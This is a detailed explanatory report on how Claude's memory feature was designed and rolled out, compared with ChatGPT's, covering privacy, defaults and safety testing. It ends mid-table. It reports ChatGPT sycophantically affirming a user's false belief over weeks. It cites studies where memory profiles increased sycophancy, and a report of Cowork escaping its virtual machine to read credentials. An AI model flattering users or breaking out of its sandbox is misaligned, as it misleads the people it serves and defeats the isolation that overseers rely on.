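# Anthropic's design of Claude's memory and the reasons it gives

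## How Claude's memory works and why Anthropic added it

Claude is a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. Since August 2025 it has been able to search a user's earlier conversations, and since September 2025 it has also kept a written record of information about the user from those conversations. Anthropic calls this record memory. OpenAI's ChatGPT has had a comparable feature since 2024. Both companies rebuilt their systems in the summer of 2026, so any description of either system applies only to a particular date.

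The designers of such a memory must decide what form to store it in, how to separate a user's different subjects, whether it is on by default, what it leaves out, and how the user can inspect and correct it. The form of storage comes first because it limits all the other choices.

### Why a chatbot forgets

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training sets before anyone uses the model. To write a reply, the model takes in text and computes a continuation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text it can use while writing is called its context window. During a conversation, the window holds what the user and Claude have written so far, so Claude can refer back to an earlier question. The conversation doesn't change the weights. When the user starts a new conversation, the window contains only what Anthropic's software puts there, and without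 a memory feature that includes nothing from earlier conversations.

Programs built on Claude used to send the whole conversation again with every turn. According to *Articles*, Anthropic's list of announcements, the company changed this on 2 November 2026, so that a program can now send the conversation once and afterwards only what is new. This reduces the data sent within a conversation but does not carry anything over to the next one.

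A product memory is therefore text about the user that software stores outside the model and places in the context window when it is relevant to a new conversation. In *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System*, a talk that followed a year of reverse engineering ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants, Khemani (2026) calls this a form of continual learning outside the weights. The stored text changes from week to week while the model stays the same. In 2023, before any of these products had a memory, users copied their background by hand from one ChatGPT thread to the next.

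### Three designs in eleven months

Anthropic's first version of Claude's memory was chat search, which let the model look through conversations already held in the user's account and stored no new text. Anthropic's *Release notes* date it to 11 August 2025. In *Claude Memory*, Willison (2025) asked Claude to list its tools, and Claude named two. The `conversation_search` tool finds past passages on a subject, and `recent_chats` fetches conversations by date.

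Suppose a user writes, "Let's continue where we left off with the budget." Before answering, the model sends a request with search terms to one of the tools, which the user sees as a step in the chat. Anthropic's software runs the search and puts the passages it finds into the context window, and the model then writes its reply with those passages in view. Anthropic calls this technique retrieval-augmented generation in its help page for the feature, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Anthropic spokesperson Ryan Donegan said at the time that the feature was not persistent memory and would not build a profile of the user, as reported in BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*.

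Search lets the model read the original conversation, so it doesn't depend on a summary that might be wrong. It can find a chat from this morning as well as one from last month, and a conversation that needs no history requires no extra processing. But search only helps if the user or the model initiates it. Suppose a programmer explains in spring that the whole team is stuck on an old version of Python, then asks in summer for a quick script. Nothing in the request indicates that an earlier chat matters, so the model may well write the script for the wrong version. A search can also return a statement the user has since taken back, and the model then has to work out which of two passages is more recent.

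The memory summary, launched on 11 September 2025, dealt with the missing hint. About every 24 hours, a background process went through the user's chats outside projects and rewrote a single description of the user. Projects, which are workspaces for related chats and files, got their own memories. Anthropic's software loaded the user's description into every new conversation outside a project, so the programmer's Python version would now be in the context window before the first question.

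On the day of the launch, Khemani published an analysis that described Claude's memory design as the opposite of ChatGPT's. Willison shared the analysis a day later and had to add an update saying the new feature looked "much more similar to the OpenAI implementation".

The summary was ready at the start of each conversation, but it could be out of date. A fact from the morning might not reach a new chat until the next day's rewrite, unless the user told Claude to update the summary, in which case the next conversation had it. Every new conversation also had to include the whole summary, relevant or not. Summarizing can also introduce errors that are not in the transcript. Khemani's best example comes from ChatGPT, which used the same technique. He had discussed Thailand and Turkey with it as alternatives for one holiday. ChatGPT's profile of him recorded travel to both, in overlapping periods,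 though he had never been to Turkey. He and his partner had made the decision in person, so it was not in any chat, and more frequent rewriting would not have helped. Khemani complains that the product kept two conflicting entries and never asked him which trip had happened.

Since 10 July 2026, Claude has used memory topics, which are short, separate entries sorted by category that the model reads and updates during a conversation. Anthropic's announcement of 25 August 2026, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, gives the example of a project deadline that moves to September. The user mentions the change in passing, Claude saves it during the chat, and the next conversation starts with the new date. The user can say "remember this" but does not have to.

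This cuts the delay from as much as a day to the gap between two conversations. It also limits the spread of mistakes, because correcting one topic leaves the others unchanged, whereas the old process rewrote the whole summary each time. Taking notes during a conversation creates new risks, since the file may already contain a plan that the user drops half an hour later. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* adds that, during the old pause at the end of a chat, a user might have decided that the exchange was not worth keeping.

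Outdated entries are the other concern. If nobody mentions the September deadline again, its entry will be out of date by November unless a background process updates it, and Anthropic's help page describes no such process for topics. It is also hard to estimate how many tokens memory uses. Claude now writes memory during the chat, using tokens there, instead of in a daily job, but Anthropic doesn't say how large the topics are or how many a new conversation loads.

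At the end of August 2026, Anthropic's help page still carried a notice for users who thought Claude had forgotten something in the changeover. They had until 9 September to export their old summary and paste the missing part back in. A small number of business customers still use the summary. Chat search stayed available throughout and works alongside the topics on all paid plans.

### The rollout

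Anthropic sells Claude to individuals as Pro, Max and, more recently, Ultra, and to organisations as Team and Enterprise. It released memory to organisations first.

| Date | Release | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2025 | Chat search | Max, Team, Enterprise |
| 11 September 2025 | Memory summary | Team |
| 18 September 2025 | Memory summary | Enterprise |
| 23 October 2025 | Memory summary | Max at once, Pro over the next two weeks |
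| 2 March 2026 | Memory summary | Free users |
| 10 July 2026 | Memory topics replace the summary | Existing users, gradually |
| 25 August 2026 | One memory for chat and Cowork | Free, Pro and Max; Team and Enterprise where administrators allow it |
| 21 October 2026 | Claude Duet, an agent that shares the same memory | Pro and Max, as a research preview |

These dates come from the release notes, which do not always agree with the announcements. Anthropic's launch post of 11 September 2025, *Bringing memory to teams at work*, names Team and Enterprise together, but the release notes list Enterprise a week later. The post of 25 August 2026 presents writing to memory during a chat as new, although the release notes had recorded it six weeks earlier. The new development that day was that Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, gained access to what Claude kept from chats. By then, memory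 was also on by default for consumers.

The storage design has not changed since. Anthropic listed no further memory launch up to 17 November 2026, and the help page still described topics on 22 November.

### ChatGPT went the other way

OpenAI's first memory design was roughly the one Anthropic uses now, in which the model writes separate entries during the conversation. OpenAI started testing saved memories with a small share of its users on 13 February 2024 (*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024), and by September 2024 had opened them to free, Plus, Team and Enterprise accounts. Users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details on its own. According to Khemani, the complete list of saved memories then went into the context window of every conversation.

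OpenAI later criticized this design in *Dreaming*, its June 2026 announcement, writing that saved memories depended on strong cues from the user and tended to go stale. It compared using them to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. Khemani had a stale entry about an upcoming trip to Bengaluru that was still entering his conversations when he was already in San Francisco.

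OpenAI's remedy was dreaming, its name for a background process that reads past chats and composes a memory from them. The first version arrived on 10 April 2025 for paying users and ran alongside saved memories because it was not good enough to work on its own. Free users got a lighter form of the update that June. The rebuilt version of June 2026 bases memory on dreaming and revises entries as time passes, so that "you're going to Singapore in July" becomes a statement about a past trip after July. OpenAI also cut the computing power needed to serve it to free users to about a fifth, which made a free version affordable.

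Within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI shifted its emphasis from notes taken during the chat to background synthesis, while Anthropic replaced background synthesis with notes taken during the chat. OpenAI's objection to saved memories appears to apply to Claude's topics too. Claude's topics differ, though, in that the model updates existing entries and, according to Anthropic, needs no explicit cue to save something. Whether this is enough to keep entries from going out of date is an empirical question, and only OpenAI has published relevant data.

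OpenAI tested how well each of ChatGPT's three memory systems recalls facts about the user. AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul* reports scores of 41.5% for the saved memories of 2024, 67.9% for the combined system of 2025 and 82.8% for the 2026 version. Aesop Academy (2026) gives the same figures for the last two. Answering each test prompt well requires a particular fact from earlier chats. In OpenAI's example, a diver asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup" without naming the camera. The model gets credit if its reply correctly uses the relevant context.

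That is worth measuring, and a doubling in two years is a large gain, even if the newest system still fails on about one prompt in six. But OpenAI wrote the test and ran it on its own product. A recall test also checks mainly whether a memory contains the right fact, and is a much weaker measure of how many wrong facts it contains. Khemani's profile could have scored full marks on a question about Thailand while still listing the Turkish trip. A second OpenAI test is better suited to detecting outdated entries, because the right answers depend on how much time has passed. AI Tool Briefing reports that the original saved memories scored 9.4% on it. A test of this kind would show whether Claude's topics share that weakness, but Anthropic's announcements give no score on either OpenAI test.

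### What it costs to carry a profile

Khemani's talk offers a way to think about the price of these designs. A profile that goes into every conversation costs money twice, once when the system updates it and again each time a conversation loads it:

total cost = (updates × cost per update) + (conversations × tokens in the profile × price per token)

He estimated that Claude's memory summary was about 1,000 tokens of full sentences, refreshed every 24 hours, and that ChatGPT's profile was about 4,000 tokens, packed with keywords and refreshed every few days. If a user starts one conversation a day for ten days, Claude loads 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 tokens of profile and ChatGPT loads 10 × 4,000 = 40,000. In the same period, Claude rewrites its summary ten times, while ChatGPT rewrites its profile three or four times if "every few days" means every three. Anthropic was putting relatively more resources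 into keeping a short text current, and OpenAI into loading a long one.

Nobody keeps everything because it would cost too much. Khemani imagines a 400,000-token profile that the best available models update after every conversation. Loading that profile into the same ten conversations would take four million tokens, not counting anything the user typed.

The figures are an outsider's estimates, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has confirmed the sizes or the schedules. The sum counts one load per conversation, but real bills also depend on how the software reuses text it has already processed. The figure for Claude describes the summary that Anthropic retired in July 2026, so it doesn't measure the size of the topics.

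### The reason Anthropic gives

The reason Anthropic gives for memory is convenience. In its launch post of September 2025, it promised to spare teams "the need to re-explain context", giving the examples of sales staff who track a client across several deals and managers who follow a project for months. When memory came to individual subscribers that October, the company wrote that "the friction of starting over disappears", a line quoted in BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers*. In its August 2026 post, it again promised "less re-explaining". OpenAI had given the same reason in 2024, when it said memory would save users from repeating themselves.

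Anthropic's reason fits the order in which the designs arrived. With chat search, users still had to ask Claude to look up their history. The summary made asking unnecessary, the topics removed the day's wait, and the link with Cowork meant that users didn't have to brief a second product from scratch. Anthropic may also have had another reason. The Next Web points out that the context an assistant holds makes it hard to leave, which gives any company in this market a motive to accumulate it. Anthropic does not mention that motive in either launch post, though it does let users take their memory to a competitor.

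Neither post mentions any interests of Claude's own, although Anthropic treats it as an open question whether Claude has interests that matter morally, and has discussed memory in that context. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have, notes that Claude "can lack persistent memory" and lists this among its differences from humans. It asks Claude to think afresh about what memory and continuity mean for an entity like itself, and warns that unexamined human fears about self-continuity could distort its judgment. Anthropic also interviews its models about their situation and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new releases. In the February 2026 interviews for Claude Opus 4.6, according to the website AI Productivity, the model named its lack of continuity as a significant concern and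 asked for some form of persistent memory. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, said it would prefer some kind of memory and some feedback on how its actions affect users, according to *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, a review on the forum LessWrong. It is uncertain how much such answers reveal, and Anthropic says in the constitution that it doubts whether Claude's reports about its inner states are accurate. The memory that Anthropic sells would meet these wishes only in part, since it gives Claude information about one user, in that user's own conversations, and none about how its advice turned out for anyone else.

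## Keeping one subject out of another

A memory that saves users from repeating themselves can also carry facts into conversations where they don't belong. TechRadar's *ChatGPT Project-only memory is live* gives the example of a group trip with one vegetarian, whose diet should affect the restaurant tips for that trip but not the user's later conversations. OpenAI calls the problem "context spillover" and says it matters in client work. A consultant with two competing clients could find a detail of one client's plans in a draft for the other. Private matters can also affect help with work, as when someone who has discussed a job search with Claude asks for help with a performance review.

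In these cases the stored fact is correct, but the software has put it in the wrong context window. The designer needs a rule about which stored text may enter which conversation, because better recall doesn't help.

### Project memory, from separate to shared

When Anthropic launched the memory summary in September 2025, it gave each project its own memory. Anthropic said this would keep product launch planning separate from client work, and that the boundaries would serve as "a safety guardrail that keeps sensitive conversations contained". Engadget's *Claude can now compartmentalize as part of a major memory upgrade* reported that information from work conversations would not "bleed over" into personal chats.

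Anthropic kept this separation when it moved to memory topics. Around the end of August 2026, it still described each project's context as separate from other projects and from chats outside projects, but by November it had changed the default. Anthropic now says that a chat inside a project draws on both the project's own memory and the memory from chats outside projects. New entries go into the project's memory, but Claude can also use them in chats outside the project. Chats in one project still can't draw on another project's memory. To restore the old separation, a user has to turn off "Use account memory" on the project's page.

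Anthropic's release notes up to 12 November 2026 have no entry for this change, and its help pages give no reason for it. The obvious guess is convenience, since under the old rule a user who had told Claude how to lay out a report had to repeat it in every project. But a single switch appears to control both whether general preferences reach a project and whether the project's contents can surface outside it, which the guardrail was there to prevent. A user who wants the preferences inside must now accept that risk. The few business customers who still have the old memory summary keep full separation by default.

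Chat search has its own boundary, which Anthropic has not changed. Claude can search all chats outside projects from an ordinary chat, but only the same project's chats from a project chat. Anthropic's *How can I create and manage projects?* explains that users can move chats into, out of and between projects. If a user moves a chat out of a project, Claude can presumably search it from any ordinary chat, and Anthropic doesn't say what happens to anything Claude had already saved to memory from it. The same page still has a note that chats in a project share no context unless the user adds it to the project's uploaded material, which can't be right for a project with memory on.

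A full reset permanently deletes the general memory and every project's memory. Deleting a project removes only that project's memory.

### Where a confidential date can reappear

A product manager might tell Claude that a new product will launch on 14 March and that the date is confidential. The kind of chat and the month determine where that date can appear again.

| Where the manager typed the date | Where it could reappear, end of August 2026 | Where it can reappear by default, November 2026 |
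|---|---|---|
| A chat in the launch project | Other chats in that project | Other chats in that project, and chats outside projects |
| An ordinary chat | Other ordinary chats and cloud Cowork tasks | Other ordinary chats, cloud Cowork tasks, and chats in any project that uses account memory |
| An incognito chat | No later conversation | No later conversation |

The software permits the date in these places, though Claude may never find it relevant in any of them. But a remark in an ordinary chat can now reach a project for an outside client, which it could not do in August.

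Information may also pass indirectly from one project to another. Claude can use the launch project's memory in an ordinary chat, and it saves topics while the user chats. If it saves the date again in that chat, the new entry belongs to the general memory, which the client's project can read. Anthropic's help page doesn't address this case.

The manager could instead turn memory off for one chat, from the "+" menu, before sending the first message. Claude then neither reads memory nor adds to it. But the chat stays in the history, and chat search can still find it. If the manager later asks in an ordinary chat what the plan for March was, a search could find the date in that earlier chat.

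### Incognito chats

Anthropic launched incognito chats on the same day as the memory summary and made them available to all users, including those on the free plan. A user starts one by clicking a ghost icon when opening a new chat. The icon doesn't appear inside projects, where the nearest substitute is turning memory off for a single chat. In an incognito chat, Claude doesn't use existing memory or save anything to it, and the conversation doesn't appear in later searches. The user can't convert it into a regular chat or reopen it once it's closed.

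In incognito chats, Claude still has access to the user's profile settings, including custom styles and personal preferences, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. If a user has written "I run a bakery in Leeds" in the preferences box, Claude can see that sentence in every incognito chat.

Anthropic recommended incognito mode for "confidential strategy discussions", among other uses, but it keeps a copy of these chats for 30 days by default, or longer if an Enterprise customer chooses. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic adds memory to Claude Team and Enterprise, incognito for all*, a spokesperson gave safety and legal requirements as the reasons for keeping the copies. On consumer accounts, if Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a violation of its usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists no exemption for incognito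 chats.

Anthropic doesn't use incognito chats to improve Claude, even when the user has agreed to training on other conversations. *Is my data used for model training?* says Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces the usage policy. It doesn't say whether that includes flagged incognito chats, so those may be an exception.

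On a work account, incognito chats stay out of the employee's chat history and Claude's memory, but the organisation's retention policy still governs the stored copy. Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts therefore receive incognito chats in their data exports, and Enterprise customers can also retrieve them through the Compliance API, an interface for compliance software. If an employee asks about a medical problem in an incognito chat, the employer can still read it.

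### What ChatGPT offers instead

OpenAI added project-only memory to ChatGPT in August 2025, a few weeks before Claude's project memory. With project-only memory, ChatGPT uses other conversations in the project, ignores memories saved outside it, and carries nothing from the project into later chats elsewhere. In *ChatGPT release notes*, Willison called it the feature he had most wanted from ChatGPT's memory. He had asked in May for control over which older conversations the model considers.

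ChatGPT users had to choose this separation by changing a new project's memory setting from "Default" to "Project-only", according to TechRadar. Claude separated projects automatically at the time, so Anthropic had the more cautious default. Since Anthropic changed this in the autumn of 2026, both companies have left the decision to the user.

ChatGPT's temporary chat used to work without memory, as Claude's incognito chats do. Under the 2026 rules in OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the user now picks "Personalized" or "Unpersonalized" before the first message, and a personalized chat can use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins. Neither kind adds to memory while it remains temporary, but the user can now save either kind afterwards as a regular chat. Depending on the account's settings, ChatGPT may then draw on the saved chat in future replies, and OpenAI may use it to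 improve its models.

OpenAI gives no reason for the change on that page. One benefit is that a user can ask a one-off question with the usual background in place, without adding anything to memory. OpenAI also doesn't state which option is preselected. It writes that users can turn personalization off, which suggests that it starts on, but the menu on phones has the label "Unpersonalized", which suggests that it starts off. Users need to check before they start a conversation, because they can't switch afterward.

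Unlike Claude's incognito chat, an unpersonalized temporary chat in ChatGPT leaves out custom instructions. ChatGPT may still use limited context from earlier conversations for safety in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI and Anthropic store these chats in much the same way. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days, and eligible Enterprise customers can retrieve it during that time.

ChatGPT also has locked chats, described in OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. A locked chat can read regular memory, but new messages in it do not personalize regular chats. Claude's projects have no such one-way setting. With one, Claude could use the product manager's general preferences inside the project without carrying the launch date into other chats.

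### The memory shared with Cowork

Anthropic gave chat and Cowork one memory on 25 August 2026. Facts from either product could now carry over to the other, provided the Cowork task ran in the cloud. Anthropic's help page at the time listed no setting to keep the two separate.

Anthropic's reason was again that users would have less to explain. In one of its examples, a user works out a conference agenda in chat and then asks Cowork for the budget, and Cowork already has the headcount, the city and the speakers. In another, a user explains once how the team defines its metrics, and every later quarterly presentation uses those definitions.

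The Next Web objects that Cowork takes actions as well as chatting. In a chat, a misplaced fact appears in a reply that the user reads before using it, but an agent can put that fact into a document or email for someone else. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude became able to send email and edit files through Microsoft 365 on 7 July, seven weeks before the memories merged. With those tools on, Claude could include a confidential launch date in a routine update to a customer.

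The Next Web also cites researchers who found in July that Cowork could read credentials on a Mac after escaping its local virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to isolate it from the real one. The worry about misplaced facts doesn't depend on this finding, which is weak evidence against the shared memory. Cowork was running on the user's own computer, and local sessions don't use memory.

The permission settings offer some protection. In *Cowork and chat become one Claude*, Vonk (2026) explains that under Manual, the default, Claude asks before each action, while under Auto it continues after automated safety checks. But even under Manual, the user has to notice that one line of a draft email doesn't belong there. Vonk warns that because the setting applies to a whole conversation, a user may switch to Auto once and forget about it.

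At first, the shared memory did not cover Cowork sessions on the user's own computer or Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic is now ending the exception for local sessions for individual subscribers. Pro and Max users can run local sessions only for tasks they started on the device before 6 October 2026. New tasks run in the cloud, and the "Only on your computer" setting was due to disappear on that date, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Cowork Merger* (2026). Claude Desktop is also moving projects that users created from a local folder into their Claude accounts. The files stay on the computer, but if memory is on, a copy of the project's memory goes to the account, according to Anthropic's *Organize your tasks with projects in Claude Cowork*.

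Anthropic is testing a new version of projects, starting with Claude Code. In this version, Claude splits the work into parallel threads, and each thread starts with the project's memory. Anthropic's *What are projects?* doesn't say whether these threads also read the user's general memory.

On 16 September 2026 Anthropic went further and began merging chat and Cowork themselves, first for Pro and Max subscribers. In the merged version, Claude decides whether a request needs a quick answer or a long task, so users no longer choose a mode. There is still no boundary between the two memories, and the merged version no longer has two separate products for one to divide. Digital Matters notes that an account with the new version can't switch back.

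Users can still separate their work by subject or task. They can put a client's work in a project with account memory off, or run a single chat or Cowork task without memory, though Anthropic's help page did not yet list the second option at the end of August. For confidentiality, this is arguably better than separating work by product, since one client's work may need both quick answers and long tasks. But users have to see the need for separation in advance, because the memory setting locks once a chat or task begins.

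In one case, Anthropic makes the choice for users. Since 5 November 2026, subscribers in the United States have been able to link their bank accounts to Claude. Anthropic designed Claude so that once it has used those accounts in a chat, it saves nothing from that chat to memory and does not search that chat later.

The merger also made incognito chats less useful by comparison. They still open in the previous version of Claude, and Claude can't create files or run code in them. Vonk objects that people with good reasons to keep work separate lose the benefits of the new version. Someone with a confidential salary spreadsheet, for example, would want Claude to run calculations on it. Anthropic lists no such restriction for a regular chat with memory off, though it stays in the history, where chat search can find it.

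## Who switches memory on, what it leaves out and how it was tested

Project settings, incognito chats and the switch for a single chat all work only if the user thinks about memory before the conversation starts. Many people never open the settings, so whether Claude keeps anything from their chats depends on the default.

### From opt-in to on by default

When Anthropic launched the memory summary in September 2025, it called memory "fully optional" and told users to enable it in their settings. Memory was opt-in, so Claude remembered nothing until the user agreed. Enterprise accounts also had an organisation-wide switch that was on by default, but it only let employees choose for themselves whether to use memory. Individual subscribers had the same choice a month later, when MacRumors' *Anthropic Brings Automatic Memory to Claude Pro and Max Users* (2025) reported that Max users "can turn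 it on now". When free users got memory in March 2026, Engadget's *Anthropic brings memory to Claude's free plan* still described it as an "option" that users enabled.

By 25 August 2026, memory was on by default for Free, Pro and Max accounts. Anthropic's release notes don't record when this changed, and the August entry only lists the defaults at that time. The best evidence for the date is Glennon's guide for Syracuse University, *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*, which lists memory as on by default and describes the daily summary that Anthropic began to replace on 10 July. The change therefore probably came between March and July, unless the university's accounts had their own settings.

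Anthropic gave no reason for the new consumer default in its August announcement. The motive may have been commercial, though this is an inference from the timing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) described the March release as an attempt to keep a sudden wave of new consumers. A memory that fills up without any action by the user would serve that aim better than one that most users never find.

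| Date | Individual accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Off until the user turns it on | Off until the user turns it on; Enterprise owners can block it |
| End of August 2026 | On | Off |
| November 2026 | On | On for members of most organisations created since 31 October 2026; off for members of older ones until they turn it on |

In August, Anthropic announced that business administrators controlled whether memory was available and that each employee started with it off, but wrote on its help page that memory was off for the whole organisation until an owner turned it on. The Next Web considered the difference between the consumer and business defaults deliberate, because it left the decision to a compliance team. Anthropic has since begun to close that gap for new customers. Owners still can't turn memory on for an individual member, and Anthropic keeps it off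 by default in organisations that handle health data under the American HIPAA rules, on its government platforms and in Claude for Teachers.

Unlike memory, chat search has been on by default from the beginning in every account Anthropic gave it to. Claude could therefore search the old conversations of a paying user who had never agreed to memory in 2025. In *You can now give Claude access to memories of previous conversations*, Schwartz wrote that having to ask for a search might be an advantage over ChatGPT, but that users would have to remember the feature existed.

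### How far the two companies differed

Quartz reported in 2024 that ChatGPT's memory was on by default from its first release that year. When OpenAI extended memory to all past conversations in April 2025, it left the extension off for people who had already opted out of memory. Everyone else on the eligible plans got it without making a new choice. An OpenAI spokesperson explained to the New York Times that August that ChatGPT is most helpful with memory enabled. DT Next reprinted the report as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*.

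It was therefore fair in 2025 to describe memory at the two companies as "opt-in against opt-out", leaving aside chat search. That description is now wrong for consumers, because both companies turn memory on by default. The products still differ when a user turns it off. Claude never adds conversations held while memory was paused, even after the user turns it back on. ChatGPT may create memories from any chats still in the history once memory is on again, and OpenAI's exception for rare safety cases applies even while memory is off. For businesses with regulated workspaces, OpenAI leaves its improved memory off by default.

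A reasonable argument for having memory on from the start is that new users, whose memory is still empty, can't yet judge how useful it will be. The people who repeat themselves most may also never find the setting to turn it on. The argument for opt-in is that a chat doesn't look like something that keeps a record of the user. Glennon writes that Claude builds its picture of the user "quietly, in the background", and a person who has never opened the settings has not meaningfully agreed to that. Turning memory off also has a minor drawback, because the monthly recap, a separate feature that Anthropic introduced in July 2026, requires memory to be on.

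The Next Web's objection that saving during the chat removes the pause for second thoughts is more serious now that memory is on by default. In 2025 users had chosen to turn memory on, but now Claude can save remarks during a chat for users who never turned it on. Starting a chat with memory off doesn't help someone whose conversation turns private halfway through, though they can still ask Claude to forget what it saved. The old pause was also weak protection, because the product didn't prompt users to decide anything during it.

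### What Claude may store

At launch, Anthropic limited the memory summary mainly to work. Claude was to learn the user's role, projects, and preferences for communication and code. In the August 2026 version, Anthropic described the scope as everyday context and added "the people and places in your work and life" to the list. Claude can now remember the name of a user's manager and how that manager likes to receive updates, which is one of Anthropic's examples. The manager may have no Claude account and no way of knowing about the entry.

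By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive topics in memory, such as health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity. A user can change this with a setting called "Include sensitive topics in memory". Claude also offers the choice in a one-time notice when it first declines to save something for this reason. In business accounts, the organisation has to allow the setting before an employee can opt in.

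Anthropic says it offers the choice because "what some consider sensitive, others may consider useful". Its example is a gluten allergy, which Claude has to take into account when it suggests recipes for the week. An allergy is health information, but if memory leaves it out, the user has to mention it before every meal plan.

*Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?*, by Harrison Dupré, retells a Wall Street Journal story that shows the opposite risk. A software engineer in Utah mentioned his divorce to ChatGPT while planning summer travel, and for weeks afterwards it kept turning unrelated conversations back to his marriage. Claude's default might not have prevented this, since Anthropic doesn't name divorce or family trouble among its examples of sensitive topics, and "the people in your life" could cover a spouse.

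When the setting is on, Claude shows a notice above the message box each time it saves something sensitive. Anthropic requires this notice for saving, so older versions of the mobile app that can't display it don't save the topic. Claude does not go back and save anything from before the user opted in, and turning the setting off removes the sensitive entries already in memory.

David Gewirtz of ZDNET objected to the notices, The Next Web reports. A person who is struggling and wants help may not find it reassuring to see a warning every time the subject comes up. That is a real drawback, but the notices are needed because one setting covers every sensitive subject. Someone who turns it on for an allergy has also allowed Claude to record a depressive episode or a change of religion, and may not realise this until a notice appears. Separate settings for health, politics and religion would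 let Anthropic show fewer notices without surprising anyone.

Anthropic says Claude won't save government identification numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history, immigration status or anything that violates Anthropic's usage policy to memory, even if the user asks. Claude tells the user when it can't save something for one of these reasons.

These limits don't apply to chat search, which can still find a diagnosis that a paying user discussed in an ordinary chat. Claude also has to recognise a sensitive topic before it can leave it out. For example, "My sister drives me to the clinic on Tuesdays" is about family, a weekly appointment and probably an illness, and Anthropic doesn't explain how Claude classifies such a sentence.

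### OpenAI's promise about health

OpenAI addressed the same problem in February 2024, when it said it was taking steps to "steer ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information", such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. Claude's present default is similar, but OpenAI offered no separate setting and was describing an aim of its training.

OpenAI is now less reassuring on its main help page for memory. It warns that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT", and advises people who don't want this to review their settings or use an unpersonalized temporary chat. But it still says in *Your year with ChatGPT*, a help page for another feature, that it trains ChatGPT not to remember health details proactively. Both statements can be true if the training sometimes fails, or if it covers saved memories better than what ChatGPT draws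 from past chats.

Remembered health information can be valuable. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), OpenAI's personalisation lead, Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, described asking ChatGPT which vaccinations to get before a trip. A nurse had suggested four, and ChatGPT recommended a fifth based on earlier lab results that Wadsworth Kaplan had uploaded. The example comes from the company that sells ChatGPT and doesn't settle whether the fifth vaccination was medically necessary, but it shows the kind of help users give up when they keep health information out of memory.

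### Anthropic's safety reasons and its tests

Anthropic said at launch that memory "introduces new safety considerations", and gave this as its reason for starting with teams at work. It wanted the feature to be useful in professional settings while avoiding sensitive conversations, and planned to keep testing before making memory more widely available. Less than six months later, all users had access. The value of a phased release as a safety measure depends on what the company learns along the way. Neither the release notes for March 2026 nor the August announcement includes findings from the earlier phases.

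Anthropic described one round of tests, which it ran before memory reached individual subscribers in October 2025. In a statement quoted by BGR, it said the tests covered "sensitive wellbeing-related topics and edge cases". Anthropic checked whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns in a conversation, lead to "over-accommodation" (giving way to the user too readily), or help people get around Claude's safeguards.

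Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) said these tests were run to confirm that memory would not cause such problems. Anthropic's own wording, quoted in Dataconomy's *Anthropic gives Claude a real memory and lets users edit it directly* (2025), was less comforting. The company said it had found areas where Claude's responses "needed refinement" and had made "targeted adjustments to how memory functions".

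Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing that it found problems. But its statement doesn't include the test method, the failure rates or a description of the adjustments, so outsiders can't tell how serious the problems were or whether the changes solved them. The tests also concerned the daily summary, which has since been replaced by topics. For topics, Anthropic says on its help page only that it applies safeguards and conducts evaluations.

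### Memory and delusional conversations

Two months before that statement, the New York Times published a story about Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto. Over 21 days and about 300 hours in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT told him the discovery was real.

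Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, thought cross-chat memory might be making such conversations worse. A new chat normally lets the model look at an idea without the story that came before, but with memory on, Toner said, "it's actually not fresh". The reporters added that a rise in reports of delusional chats seemed to coincide with the feature.

The coincidence in time is weak evidence. The report dates the feature to February 2025, while OpenAI says it extended memory to all past conversations on 10 April. In late April, OpenAI also released a version of GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. Harrison Dupré describes families who trace a crisis to the April memory update, and lawsuits against OpenAI that mention it, but also identifies the flattering model as a possible cause. People have had similar crises with other chatbots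 too.

A small experiment in the same New York Times report is more informative. The reporters gave Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from Brooks's conversation, with fewer than 20 messages as context, and had them write the next reply. Both models encouraged him much as ChatGPT had. Yet when Brooks described the theory to Gemini in a new chat, it put the chance that the theory was true close to zero. This suggests that earlier conversation can lead a model to encourage a belief it would otherwise doubt, which is the mechanism Toner feared. The reporters did not test a memory feature, though, and a memory entry carries over much less text than a transcript.

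### Studies with and without a profile

Researchers have since measured a milder form of the problem, called sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks. The students asked an average of 90 questions each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum. In each case, forum members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

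Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, and with a short memory profile distilled from those conversations. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
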